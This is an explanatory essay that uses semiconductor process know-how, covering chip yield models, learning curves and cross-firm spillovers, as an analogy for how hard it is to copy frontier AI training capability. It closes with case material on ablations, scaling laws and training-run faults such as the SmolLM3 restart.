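# Semiconductor process know-how as an analogy for hard-to-copy AI capability

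## Making a chip, training a model, and what a follower has to copy

Semiconductor process know-how is the practical knowledge a company uses to turn silicon wafers into working chips at a profit, such as how to set each machine, what order to run the steps in, and what to change when chips come out faulty. Only a handful of companies have this knowledge for the most advanced chips. Studying them may help show how long a leading developer of artificial intelligence (AI) can stay ahead of its rivals, because training a frontier model may depend on the same kind of knowledge. The comparison may not hold, though, because a trained model is a computer file and can be copied.

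A surprising amount of the science behind chipmaking is public. Universities teach it, and chipmakers present their new transistors at conferences. At the International Electron Devices Meeting in December 2024, the Taiwanese company TSMC gave a short course, a tutorial and a paper on its coming 2nm generation (TSMC, 2024). The 2nm paper had more than 60 co-authors, and more than 2,200 researchers attended the meeting, according to the trade journalist Lammers. From the 1990s the industry also kept a shared roadmap of the tasks that chipmakers, toolmakers and academics had to finish to keep progress on schedule, according to the computing magazine Communications of the ACM.

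Chipmakers do not publish everything. Jones (2025), in *IEDM 2025*, called the 2nm paper marketing because it contained no pitches (the distances between repeated features on a chip), no memory-cell size and only relative graphs. But rivals can measure such things once the chip is on sale, so withholding them cannot explain much of why so few companies can make these chips. Wong and Plummer (2023), in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, listed only TSMC, Samsung and Intel as able to make logic chips (processors) below 10nm at commercial scale. Three years later, the same three companies were introducing the 2nm generation. Intel and Samsung had chips of that class on the market in the first quarter of 2026, and TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) expected TSMC's in the third. Newcomers have also needed more than public science and government money.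 *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) found no country outside the United States whose chip industry grew up without substantial foreign technology.

### From wafer to working chip

Engineers first lay out a chip's circuits in software, mostly from blocks they already know work. Toolmakers turn the layout into masks, the stencils a factory uses to print each layer. The factory, or fab, then builds up the circuits on a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon.

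*6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* (Li, 2023), a guide from the Dutch machine maker ASML, describes how a fab makes one layer of a chip. One machine deposits a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. A lithography machine projects a much smaller image of the mask's pattern onto the resist, whose chemistry changes where the light falls. The fab washes away part of the resist and etches the pattern with gas or liquid. Where it needs transistors, it also fires ions into the silicon to adjust how well the material conducts. Then it strips off the remaining resist and starts the next layer. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Coarser layers can use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, typically at 193 nanometres.

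A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and each has to line up with the others to within nanometres, according to ASML's *How microchips are made*. A speck of dust can ruin a chip, so fabs keep their air about 10,000 times cleaner than the air outside. Making a chip involves thousands of steps and can take more than three months.

At the end the fab tests the chips, cuts the wafer apart and packages the ones that work. The share that works is the yield, and profit depends on it. Processing a wafer costs the same whether half of its chips work or nearly all of them, so halving the yield doubles the cost of each good chip. High yield is hard to achieve because small losses at each step compound. If a process has 1,000 steps and each one independently leaves 99.9 percent of the chips unharmed, only 37 percent survive all of them. At 99.99 percent per step, 90 percent survive.

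Before any of this, someone has to develop the process, a stage that Wong and Plummer say policy discussions often ignore. Engineers plan the steps, agree with toolmakers on what future machines must do, try the sequence on a small scale and then scale it up to high-volume production. They often do this in the same place as the fab and with some of the same skilled workers. Wong and Plummer see this stage as a high barrier to entry because companies learn it slowly and much of the knowledge depends on people's experience. The result is a process node, a generation of chipmaking technology with a name such as 7nm. The number no longer measures any particular length.

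Some companies have done much better at this than others. TSMC, which the Taiwanese government established in 1987, was the first pure foundry, a firm that only manufactures chips designed by others. It began with older technologies and had nearly caught up with the leaders by about 2000. In the second quarter of 2026 it held 72.5 percent of the foundry market, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026).

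The American company Intel designs chips and makes them in its own fabs. Wong and Plummer estimate that it was once about three years ahead of everyone else but had fallen about three years behind by 2023 because several successive process nodes were late.

SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's national champion and the third-largest foundry, with 5.4 percent of the market. By early 2022 it was producing 14nm chips commercially and may have shipped a few with features of 7nm technology, all without EUV machines, which export controls keep out of China.

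### From data to a trained model

Training an AI model is also a long sequence, though nearly all of it happens inside computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for an international group of governments, divides it into stages. Developers first gather text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. Pretraining comes next. The model is a network of simple units, and each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. The network processes billions or trillions of examples, and whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is usually called compute. The compute, data and staff needed to build a leading system from scratch cost hundreds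 of millions of dollars.

Post-training then shapes the model's skills and behaviour. Developers train the model further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Developers alternate between training and evaluation until the test results satisfy them. The trained model is a file of weights. The choices that produced it (architecture, data mixture, settings, schedules) make up the training recipe.

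A fab repeats thousands of steps for every wafer it sells, whereas an AI developer trains a model once and copies the file, so AI has no exact counterpart to yield in volume production. The closest equivalent is the work around the final training run, when researchers try methods on small models and judge which will also work on a large one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how difficult this was at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. Small models often score no better than chance on tests of mathematics or code, so the team had to develop substitute measures before it could choose between datasets. For post-training, where theory gave little guidance, the team ran each stage several times with different settings and kept the best result.

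### Product, recipe and the next generation

A follower, meaning any company behind the frontier, can try to copy the finished product, the recipe that made it, or the ability to make the next generation. Having one does not give the company the others.

Jones reports that analysts at TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, have measured all the pitches they need to calculate the transistor density of N3E, a version of TSMC's 3nm node. These measurements show the shape of what TSMC built, but not the gas mixtures, temperatures and order of steps it used.

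Having a working process also doesn't guarantee that a company can develop the next one. GlobalFoundries started in 2009 with AMD's chip factories and took over IBM's chip manufacturing in 2015. It had engineers, fabs and processes in production, and it planned early 7nm manufacture for spring 2018, but it halted 7nm development that August. Money was a large part of the reason. Paolo Gargini, who headed the industry's roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that staying at the leading edge probably took revenue of $30 billion a year or more. It is therefore unclear how much of what GlobalFoundries lacked was knowledge.

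Qwen 3 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, is an example of the first gap in AI. Anyone can download its weights, but Alibaba has not released the base model it was built from, and leading open-weight models generally come without their training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that researchers who test reinforcement-learning methods on such models therefore cannot rule out that the training data included the test questions, and that where it did, meaningless rewards have worked as well as real ones.

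Olmo 3's developers published its data, code, intermediate versions and training logs along with the weights. Training the 32-billion-parameter version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That estimate mostly covers applying a finished recipe, and it excludes the earlier research, on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer, that produced the recipe. Someone who repeats the run gets a model that was already free to download, and still has to discover what would improve on it.

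A follower that has the recipe for one generation may lack the money or the knowledge to make the next, and how easily it can acquire that knowledge depends on the form the knowledge takes. Codified knowledge is written down, as text, code or settings, in a form that another competent team can use. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not written down, or cannot write down fully enough for others. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang distinguishes tacit or "process" knowledge from both tools and explicit instructions. He gives the example of someone who has never cooked, for whom a well-equipped kitchen and a detailed recipe are not enough. In his book *Breakneck*, which Econlib quotes, he says this knowledge exists "mostly in people's heads" and in their relationships with other technical workers.

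Knowledge can be secret without being tacit. A fab's machine settings and an AI company's training code may be closely guarded, but both are codified, so a thief could copy them onto a disk. The thief couldn't copy an engineer's tacit sense of which odd measurements to worry about. Because so much of a training recipe is code, the proportion of codified to tacit knowledge could differ a good deal between the two industries.

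### The analogy as a claim, and its rival

The analogy can be tested as a claim that a lead lasts when it depends on accumulated trial production, knowledge held by people, or equipment that a follower cannot buy. These three mechanisms lead to different predictions. If trial production is decisive, a follower with good machines and all the published science will still need many rounds of wafers, or of training runs, to catch up. If people hold the knowledge, hiring a leader's engineers should shorten the lag more than reading its papers does. If equipment is the obstacle, the lag should depend on access to machines, or to compute in AI. Soft Machines' *The semiconductor industry and economic growth theory* points out that much of a chipmaking machine's value lies in past research and process know-how, so a company that cannot buy the machine has to redo that research as well. A lead that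 depends on none of these, such as one based on an idea short enough to explain in an email, should disappear soon after others learn the idea.

The rival claim is that AI is software, and software costs almost nothing to copy. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has warned companies that build models that they may do all the hard work and find themselves "one copy away from that being commoditized" (quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth*). Narayanan and Kapur give a fuller argument in *Up the Stack*. They write that knowledge about AI spreads rapidly and that the big developers have adopted each major method nearly in step. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer models that perform much alike, open-weight models are good enough for a growing share of uses, and customers can switch at little cost. They treat TSMC as a rare exception among builders of expensive infrastructure because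 it kept its profits through a near-monopoly at the leading edge, and they think an AI developer is unlikely to gain that kind of control.

Much of this concerns profit and bears only indirectly on copying. Three AI developers can match one another while a fourth fails to catch up, and the frontier of chipmaking also has three companies.

The speed of imitation is better evidence. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins, within seven months of its release, with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several developers released similar models within months, some using several times less training compute.

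Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can fully make up the difference. Copying methods and distillation (training on another model's outputs) help them catch up, but to overtake the leaders they would have to invent better methods faster than the leaders do. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying gives them only part of what they need. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept working.

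## How chip factories learn to raise yield

Fabs get much better at making a chip as they make more of it. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, write that as much as 90 percent of early output may be faulty and that experience can bring this below 10 percent. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, going from 90 to 10 percent faulty cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth. A follower that begins later has to go through the expensive early stage after the leader has passed it. Its disadvantage could still be small if it picks up much of what the leader has learned, or brief if the next process node makes that learning obsolete.

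### Defects and chip area

The simplest model of yield uses two quantities. A is the area of the chip in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. An average chip therefore has A × D defects. If the defects land at random and any one of them ruins a chip, the Poisson distribution gives the probability that a chip has none at all, which is the expected yield:

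Y = exp(−A × D)

At a defect density (D) of 0.5 per cm², a 1 cm² chip has a yield of about 61 percent. Cutting D to 0.1 raises that to about 90 percent. For a 6 cm² chip, the same cut raises the yield from about 5 percent to about 55 percent. A process can therefore be profitable for small chips well before it is profitable for large ones.

A defect density below 0.5 is usually good, according to AnandTech's *‘Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm’*. In 2019 TSMC reported 0.09 for its 7nm process, N7, three quarters after volume production began. At that density the formula gives a yield of 91 percent for the small chip and 58 percent for the large one.

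The simple formula underestimates the yield of large chips. Leachman (2014) explains in *Yield Modeling and Analysis* that real defects cluster, so some chips have several and more chips have none than the formula predicts. Other formulas account for clustering by letting the defect density vary. For the 6 cm² chip at D = 0.5, the simple formula gives a yield of 5 percent. A common alternative from B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs gives 10 percent, and another that assumes heavier clustering gives 25 percent. The simple formula is still accurate for estimating the effect of small changes in D.

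This helps engineers decide what to fix first. The total defect density is the sum of each step or layer's contribution, so they can calculate how much cleaning up one layer would raise yield. Removing 0.05 defects per square centimetre would raise yield by about 5 percent of its current value for a 1 cm² chip and about 35 percent for a 6 cm² chip.

Besides random defects, fabs lose chips to problems that follow a recognisable pattern in place or time. For example, films often come out uneven near the edge of a wafer, which can ruin many of the chips there. In 2002 and 2003 Leachman and Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five chip companies for the industry consortium International Sematech. In eight of the eleven products they analysed, patterned losses lowered yield more than the steady background of random defects did. Fabs can usually reduce patterned losses faster, because the pattern is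 a clue to the cause.

### Tracing faults to their causes

A fab reduces losses by running wafers, testing the chips, tracing the failures to a machine or a step, changing it and running more wafers. Most of the skill is in the tracing, which Leachman describes. During production, scanners check a sample of wafers for defects at several points, and staff classify the defects. At the end, an electrical test shows which chips work. Engineers then lay a map of the failed chips over the earlier defect maps to see how often each type of defect causes a chip to fail.

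The pattern on the map can also suggest a cause. Concentric rings sometimes come from a badly calibrated machine, while a checkerboard can match the areas that the lithography machine exposes one at a time. The engineers then check what the bad wafers have in common, such as a machine, a recipe or a long wait between two steps. They may also take a failed chip apart to look for the physical cause. Finally, they add up the losses they can explain and compare the total with the fab's actual losses.

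Large problems hide smaller ones. Faults in the transistors tend to dominate early in a process, and engineers can see faults in the wiring above only after fixing them, even though the wiring faults were there from the start. Fabs also concentrate on causes they can confirm physically. As one company put it, "We work on the problems that we can see." Specks of dust are easier to confirm than slightly misshapen structures, and Leachman suspects that some companies therefore underrate faults caused by misshapen structures.

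Chip makers sometimes find a fix that works without knowing quite why. All but one of the surveyed companies had started to send each wafer through the same lithography machine for all of its critical layers. This made the fab less efficient to run, but the gain in yield outweighed this loss. The companies could not link the gain to any particular fault. Such a rule is easy to write down, and a rival that heard of it could adopt it without understanding why it works, but would otherwise have to find it by trial.

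Trials are slow because each wafer can spend months in the fab. On the 180nm process, it took 24 months from the first wafer started at any of the five companies for one of them to get its losses down to 50 percent, and 36 months for one to reach 20 percent. Losses fell by 12 percent a month on the fastest-improving product on that process and by 2.1 percent a month on the slowest, so they halved in about five months in one case and nearly three years in the other.

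### The learning curve

Economists summarise this improvement in a learning curve, which relates the cost of a unit to the number of units a firm has already made. The usual form is

c(Q) = c(1) × Q^(−b)

where Q is cumulative output. Each doubling of Q lowers the cost by the same percentage, the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20 percent, b is about 0.32. The second unit then costs 80 percent as much as the first, the fourth 64 percent and the sixteenth 41 percent.

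For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced one prominent use of that figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 US government study, which had compared average chip prices with total output. Prices are a poor guide to costs because the first firm to sell a new chip can charge a large markup that shrinks as competitors arrive. Industry-wide totals also can't show who learned from whom.

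Irwin and Klenow tried to solve both problems. They had quarterly shipments from 32 firms between 1974 and 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the standard memory chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from prices and market shares. In their model, the price p, a firm's market share s and the price elasticity of demand η satisfy

p × (1 + s/η) = marginal cost

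The elasticity, set at −1.8, measures how strongly sales respond to price. At that value, a firm with 18 percent of the market would have a marginal cost equal to 90 percent of the price. This marginal cost is net of the future savings from the experience gained by making one more chip, so a firm may sensibly sell a new chip for less than it costs to make today.

They defined a firm's experience as its own cumulative output plus a fraction of every other firm's, with separate fractions for domestic and foreign firms, and found the values that best fitted the data. The learning rate averaged about 20 percent. A chip made by another firm in the same country added 0.28 times as much experience as a firm's own chip, and one made by a foreign firm added 0.32 times as much, so borders made no real difference to how much firms learned from each other. Japanese firms, whose success worried American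 policymakers at the time, learned no faster than the others.

A firm thus learned more than three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one a rival made. But the rest of the world typically made more than three times as many chips as any single firm, so in total a firm learned more from its rivals' chips than from its own.

An example with invented quantities shows how much learning from other firms matters. Suppose a leader has made 15 units, a follower has made 1, and the learning rate is 20 percent. If neither learns from the other, the follower's cost is 15^0.32, or about 2.4, times the leader's. If each unit made by the other firm counts as a third of a unit of a firm's own experience, the leader has 15.3 units of experience and the follower has 6. The follower's cost is only about 1.35 times the leader's.

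The gap also narrows as both firms keep producing. Even without spillovers, the follower's cost is about 1.2 times the leader's once each has made another 15 units. But the follower has to survive a long period of higher costs to get that far.

The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for individual chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to drift steadily over time regardless of output, the rate for the 1-megabit generation fell from 18 percent to about 1 percent and the rate for the 4-megabit generation rose from 19 to 32 percent, but the average barely moved, at 18 percent. Cumulative output and time always rise together, so their effects are hard to separate. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, used data on DRAM makers up to 1996 and also found a rate of about 20 percent, after allowing for the sales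 that a firm's new chips take from its old ones.

The data do not show how knowledge reached rivals. Irwin and Klenow mention joint ventures, engineers who change jobs and engineers who trade information informally. A follower without such contacts might learn much less from its rivals than the average firm in their sample did.

### Learning as engineering work

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, argue that costs fall because people deliberately work to reduce them. A learning curve can give the impression that simply keeping the factory running is enough. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, summarise an earlier version of the 1998 analysis, which used defect densities from a University of California, Berkeley, study of fabs around the world. Defect density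 is a more direct measure of learning than costs inferred from prices.

Higher production volume helped these fabs improve, but they also improved faster when they assigned more engineers to experiments and organised problem-solving. Engineers were scarce, so when a fab introduced a new process, it took them away from older processes, which then improved more slowly. Some of the knowledge applied only to the plant where engineers had developed the process, and companies lost that knowledge when they moved the process to a manufacturing plant.

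If Hatch and Mowery are right, cumulative output is partly a proxy for engineering effort, because firms that make more chips can usually pay more engineers to study them. A follower with enough good engineers could then catch up with fewer wafers than a learning curve implies, but running more wafers without those engineers would raise yield less than the curve implies.

A fab's starting defect density also mattered. Fabs that began with a high one found it very difficult to catch up with those that began with a low one, especially on the most advanced processes. Appleyard and colleagues expected catching up to be hardest there, because know-how takes time to spread through journals and job-changers, so less of it is available at the frontier. The difficulty of catching up is some of the clearest evidence that trial production protects a leader, though a poor start may also mean that a company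 is generally worse at making chips.

Appleyard and colleagues simulated how yield affected chip cost for eight processes that made 4-megabit DRAMs, assuming that every wafer cost the same. A chip cost about $15 before allowing for faulty ones, and an early producer with poor yield paid almost $14 more per chip than the best producer. The differences shrank over time but remained after three years.

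Prices fell so quickly after the first chips came out that a firm lost more by entering the market late than by starting with poor yield. Companies therefore have good reason to begin production before solving every problem and to do much of their learning on chips they are already selling.

This early stage still costs TSMC money. On its second-quarter 2026 earnings call, transcribed by AllMind, the company said it expected the steep ramp-up of its 2nm process to lower its third-quarter gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points. Low yield is probably only part of the reason, since a new process also requires spending on new machines. TSMC could easily afford the drop, as it still expected a gross margin of about 66 percent.

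### Whether experience carries over

How long a firm's lead lasts depends heavily on whether its experience with one generation of chips carries over to the next. Irwin and Klenow tested this by adding a fraction of each firm's experience with the previous generation to its experience with the current one. The fraction was large enough to matter in only two of seven cases, from 4 to 16 kilobits and from 256 kilobits to 1 megabit. Market entry was consistent with this limited carryover, as seven new firms entered successfully at 64 kilobits while five existing ones left. Since a generation lasted only three to five years, Irwin and Klenow concluded that any advantage a government could buy with subsidies would probably be short-lived.

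By contrast, Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over from each generation to the next in EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. This could explain how Intel stayed in the lead for several generations. Gruber agreed with Irwin and Klenow that firms learned mostly from their own output and that it made little difference whether the rivals they learned from were domestic or foreign, but also saw some sign, which they had not, that Japanese firms learned faster than others.

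Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, studied which firms adopted a new chip manufacturing process. Firms with production experience in the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt it, while experience with older generations made no detectable difference.

All this evidence is old, and much of it is about memory chips. Goldberg and colleagues add foundries and other kinds of chips, using 17,089 responses to a survey of companies that buy wafers from foundries between 2004 and 2019. The responses include the price, wafer type and country of origin. They define a foundry's experience as its own output with a given technology, plus a fraction α of its output with other technologies and a fraction μ of other countries' output with the same technology.

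The estimated learning rate depends on which output is counted. It is 4.5 percent with only a foundry's own output in the same technology, 12.4 percent with its other technologies added, and 22.3 percent with foreign output added as well. In the full version, α is 0.18 and μ is 0.14. A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from a foreign wafer of the same technology. It also learns slightly more from one of its own wafers in another technology than from a foreign wafer in the same one. But foreign output is often more than seven times a foundry's own, so total spillovers are large, as they were for DRAM. With these values, the follower's cost in the example above would be about 1.8 times the leader's.

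The estimate rises so much because of followers' prices. When Chinese foundries began to sell 90nm wafers, they charged much less than the leaders in Taiwan and Japan had at first, and their prices then fell slowly. Goldberg and colleagues take the low starting price as a sign that the Chinese foundries had already learned from others. If they had started from nothing, the slow fall would suggest that they barely learned at all.

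Subsidies could produce the same pattern. The model allows for wage differences and constant subsidies, but Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule out that China subsidised the first years of production more heavily. They point out that followers in several other countries also started with low prices, which makes spillovers the more likely explanation.

Two features of the data weaken the comparison with the DRAM results. Goldberg and colleagues know only which country a wafer came from, so they treat each country as a single firm. This is reasonable for Taiwan, where TSMC dominates, but less so for the United States. Buyers also pay by the wafer, so a foundry's price need not fall when yield improves. One TSMC contract guaranteed a yield of at least 65 percent on the first 300 wafers, and the buyer gets the benefit of any improvement above such a minimum. The estimate may therefore miss some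 of the most important learning.

Yields are hard to compare between countries. From 2005 to 2008, buyers reported yields above 75 percent on all their orders from China but on only 89 percent of those from Taiwan, probably because Chinese foundries mostly made older kinds of chips, which are easier to make. A country can have excellent yields on older chips and still be years behind in technology.

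If carry-over is weak, a lead should last about one generation, because a follower could skip the current generation, prepare for the next and start level with everyone else. If carry-over is strong, a follower that misses one generation starts the next at a disadvantage, and the leader can stay ahead for decades. Cabral and Leiblein's result suggests an intermediate case, in which a follower must have made the generation just before but can skip most earlier ones.

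Even then, the follower's disadvantage is greatest at the start. Suppose, again for illustration, that the learning rate is 20 percent, that making a unit of the old generation adds 0.18 times as much experience as making a unit of the new one, and that rivals learn nothing from each other. The leader made 15 units of the old generation and the follower made none. When each has made 1 unit of the new generation, the follower's cost is about 1.5 times the leader's. When each has made 16, it is about 5 percent higher. But prices are also highest at the start, so the leader earns most of the early profit and can spend it on developing the next process.

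The studies may disagree partly because some process generations change more than others. Appleyard and colleagues found that processes with a higher share of new steps took longer to develop, and companies try to reuse as many steps and machines as they can. Experience should carry over better when more of the steps stay the same, so there may be no single answer for the whole industry.

Recent figures from TSMC suggest that learning carries over from one process to the next. Its 5nm process, N5, had a lower defect density than its 7nm process, N7, at the same stage. *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) describes a TSMC chart in which the 2nm process, N2, had a lower defect density two quarters before mass production than N3, N5 and N7 had at the same point. This was despite N2 being TSMC's first process with a new type of transistor, in which the gate surrounds the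 channel, a change that could have caused more problems. Tom's Hardware later reported that volume production began on schedule in the fourth quarter of 2025.

However, TSMC chose what to publish, and better machines or more engineers could explain part of the improvement. Leachman found the opposite trend at other companies after combining the Sematech survey with Berkeley data, which together covered 11 companies. Yields at the start of production and at maturity both fell with each generation from 500nm to 180nm. Those companies learned faster on the newer processes, but not by enough to offset the added difficulty.

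### Many customers, one process

TSMC told customers in 2025 that defect density falls faster when a process has a large production volume and a wide variety of products, according to Tom's Hardware. A foundry is in a good position to get both because it manufactures for many companies at once. TSMC also said that its N2 process had attracted more new chip designs than earlier processes had at the same stage.

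The advantage of volume is straightforward, since more wafers give engineers more failures to study and more chances to test a fix. Variety helps in a different way. Each design combines shapes and layers differently, so one customer's chip may expose a weakness that another's would not. Chips of different sizes also help engineers separate random defects from other losses. If Ys is the yield that would remain without random defects, then

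ln Y = ln Ys − A × D

Plotting the logarithm of yield against chip area therefore gives a line whose slope is the defect density. A foundry can make this plot from real chips of many sizes. A fab with only one product can instead treat groups of two or more neighbouring chips as single larger chips, a technique Leachman calls windowing.

A foundry can also make small chips first, earning money from them while it learns to lower its defect density enough to make large chips practical. At a defect density of 0.5, it can sell 61 percent of its 1 cm² chips, but almost all of its 6 cm² chips fail. SemiWiki reports that TSMC's shipments of chips over 5 cm², many of them for AI, were on course to grow sixfold between 2022 and 2026, and credits experience across several generations for their improving yield.

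Chipmakers keep learning from the same process for years. TSMC's 2025 annual report lists several versions of its 5nm technology still in production, including N4, which was in its fourth year of volume production. Another version, N4C, was receiving its first designs from customers. TSMC also plans to start producing a version of its 2nm technology called N2U in 2028, using what it has learned from the original (TSMC, 2026).

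TSMC seems willing to accept lower margins to gain this kind of experience. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese prices would typically have been about 9 percent higher, and margins 8.6 percentage points higher, if the foundries there had ignored the future value of experience. For Japan, the figures were only 2.2 percent and 1.6 points. Low prices bring in orders, which improve the process and make it more attractive to the next customer. Because TSMC dominates the market, it gets far more of this experience than any other foundry.

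A foundry can't keep everything it learns to itself, though. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that much of the spillover between countries comes from the foundry model, because chip designers and toolmakers work with several foundries and take what they learn from one to another. They stress that this depends on companies' choices. If designers and toolmakers stopped working with a country's foundries, those foundries would have to learn much more from their own wafers.

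## What developers learn from one training run to the next

Unlike a foundry, an AI developer seldom repeats a full-scale run, so it learns mostly from small experiments beforehand and from problems during the run. Even so, *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), by researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and trains open models, calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline". It argues that a team that trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one that trains one every year.

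They offer no measurements to support this, and the teams that release models most often may simply have more chips. But they give an unusually full account of how they trained one model, SmolLM3, including the mistakes. The model has 3 billion parameters (weights), and they trained it on 11 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

### Trying changes on small models

Developers usually start from a recipe that already works. The Chinese company Moonshot AI based its Kimi K2 model on the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, and Hugging Face began with the recipe for its own SmolLM2. Developers then run ablations, which are small training runs that each change only one thing. If a change helps, they add it to the recipe and start the next test from there.

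Published advice doesn't remove the need for these tests. One paper recommended that a quarter of the training data be code, because code seemed to improve general reasoning. When Hugging Face tried this, SmolLM3's scores on English benchmarks fell, and the team settled on 10 percent.

The SmolLM3 team ran more than 100 ablations of various sizes. A typical one trained a 1-billion-parameter model for a day and a half on eight H100 chips. That would cost under $600 at $2 per chip-hour, the price used in the Olmo 3 estimate. A fab, by contrast, may wait months for the result of one trial.

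Small experiments can mislead, though. Hugging Face found that developers can safely reject a change that hurts a small model, but need to test a change that helps one for longer, on something closer to the final model. Even rejecting a change may sometimes be a mistake. Epoch AI points out that some inventions, such as the Transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), help more as compute grows, so a small test could undervalue them. Testing at full size is often too expensive. Moonshot ran some of its ablations for Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, on a model with 3 billion.

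Developers use scaling laws to predict a large run from small ones. A scaling law relates a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the compute used in training. A common form is

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

where C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b are constants fitted to small runs. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. If runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute bring it to 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79, a run with 1,000 units should bring it to about 0.71. If the result is 0.75, the team may have a bug, or it may have adopted a method that works only on small models.

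A fab's learning curve relates cost to experience. A scaling law looks similar but relates performance to the size of a single training run with a fixed recipe. A newcomer with the same recipe, data and compute should therefore get the same result as a veteran. Experience helps a developer find a recipe with a better curve and avoid runs that fall short of that curve.

OpenAI relied on such projections for GPT-4.5, its largest model when released in February 2025. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that the gain from scaling up matched what OpenAI expected from earlier models. The blogger tmychow made a rough check from outside the company in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, using the test scores of eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute,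 was on or above the trend. The model was still a disappointment, because on some tests it did worse than a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. OpenAI announced plans to retire the model a month and a half after its release. A developer can therefore predict the loss accurately and still misjudge which model is worth training.

### Faults in the large run

Some faults in training runs are physical. According to a talk on sam.onl (2026), Meta's largest Llama 3 model trained on about 16,000 H100 graphics processing units (GPUs), the usual chips for AI training, and had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software restarted the run automatically after 99 percent of them. Staff had to restart training by hand 35 times for OPT-175B, an older Meta model. Meta published the logbook of that run, and Lockwood recommends it in *LLM training at scale* for its details of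 errors and fixes over two months on about 1,000 GPUs.

The Llama 3 numbers work out to about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would fail every five hours, and a run on 100,000 would fail every half hour. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* starts from the same rate and concludes that developers can cope by saving frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which a run can resume.

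Other faults barely exist at small scale. PyTorch, a standard software library for training models, opens thousands of small files when it loads. This is harmless on one machine, but 50,000 processes doing it at once can overload a supercomputer's shared storage. A course on large-scale training from Argonne National Laboratory (2026) now teaches the remedy, which is to stop every process from reading the shared files.

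Training can also become unstable, with the loss suddenly jumping when it should fall smoothly. *LLM360 K2* (2025), which describes an open 65-billion-parameter model unrelated to Kimi K2, reports that some of these spikes did no harm while others damaged the model. After a damaging spike, the developers went back to an earlier checkpoint and retrained from there to avoid the spike. A fab can't return an etched wafer to an earlier state in this way.

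Researchers don't fully understand why spikes happen, according to Hugging Face, only that they become more common at larger scale. To prevent them, developers therefore rely heavily on methods that have worked before, which may not work everywhere. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with MuonClip, an algorithm for adjusting a model's weights that also limits some of them to keep training stable. *Musec* (2026) tested MuonClip on much smaller models. It did about as well as the alternatives when each adjustment was small, but with large adjustments it did worse than the paper's own method, and training failed on some models. A rival can easily copy MuonClip but still has to find out where it stops working.

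### How SmolLM3 came to restart

SmolLM3's main run slowed sharply within hours of launch. One cause was that the full dataset had overfilled a storage system shared with other teams. The researchers copied the data onto each machine, but the slowdowns continued. They could reproduce them on any single machine, which ruled out faulty hardware. Then they noticed that the slowdowns shrank when they cut the planned run from about 3 million steps to 32,000. The program that fed data to the model was building an index that grew with the number of steps, and the ablations had been too short to expose the problem.

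The team replaced this program with the one it had used for SmolLM2, and the loss became noisier. This reminded the researchers of a data-shuffling fault they had found a few years earlier. They checked and found that the replacement read long documents in order, so one poor file could fill a whole batch. Anyone looking at the log could have seen the noise, but the researchers knew where to look because they remembered the earlier fault.

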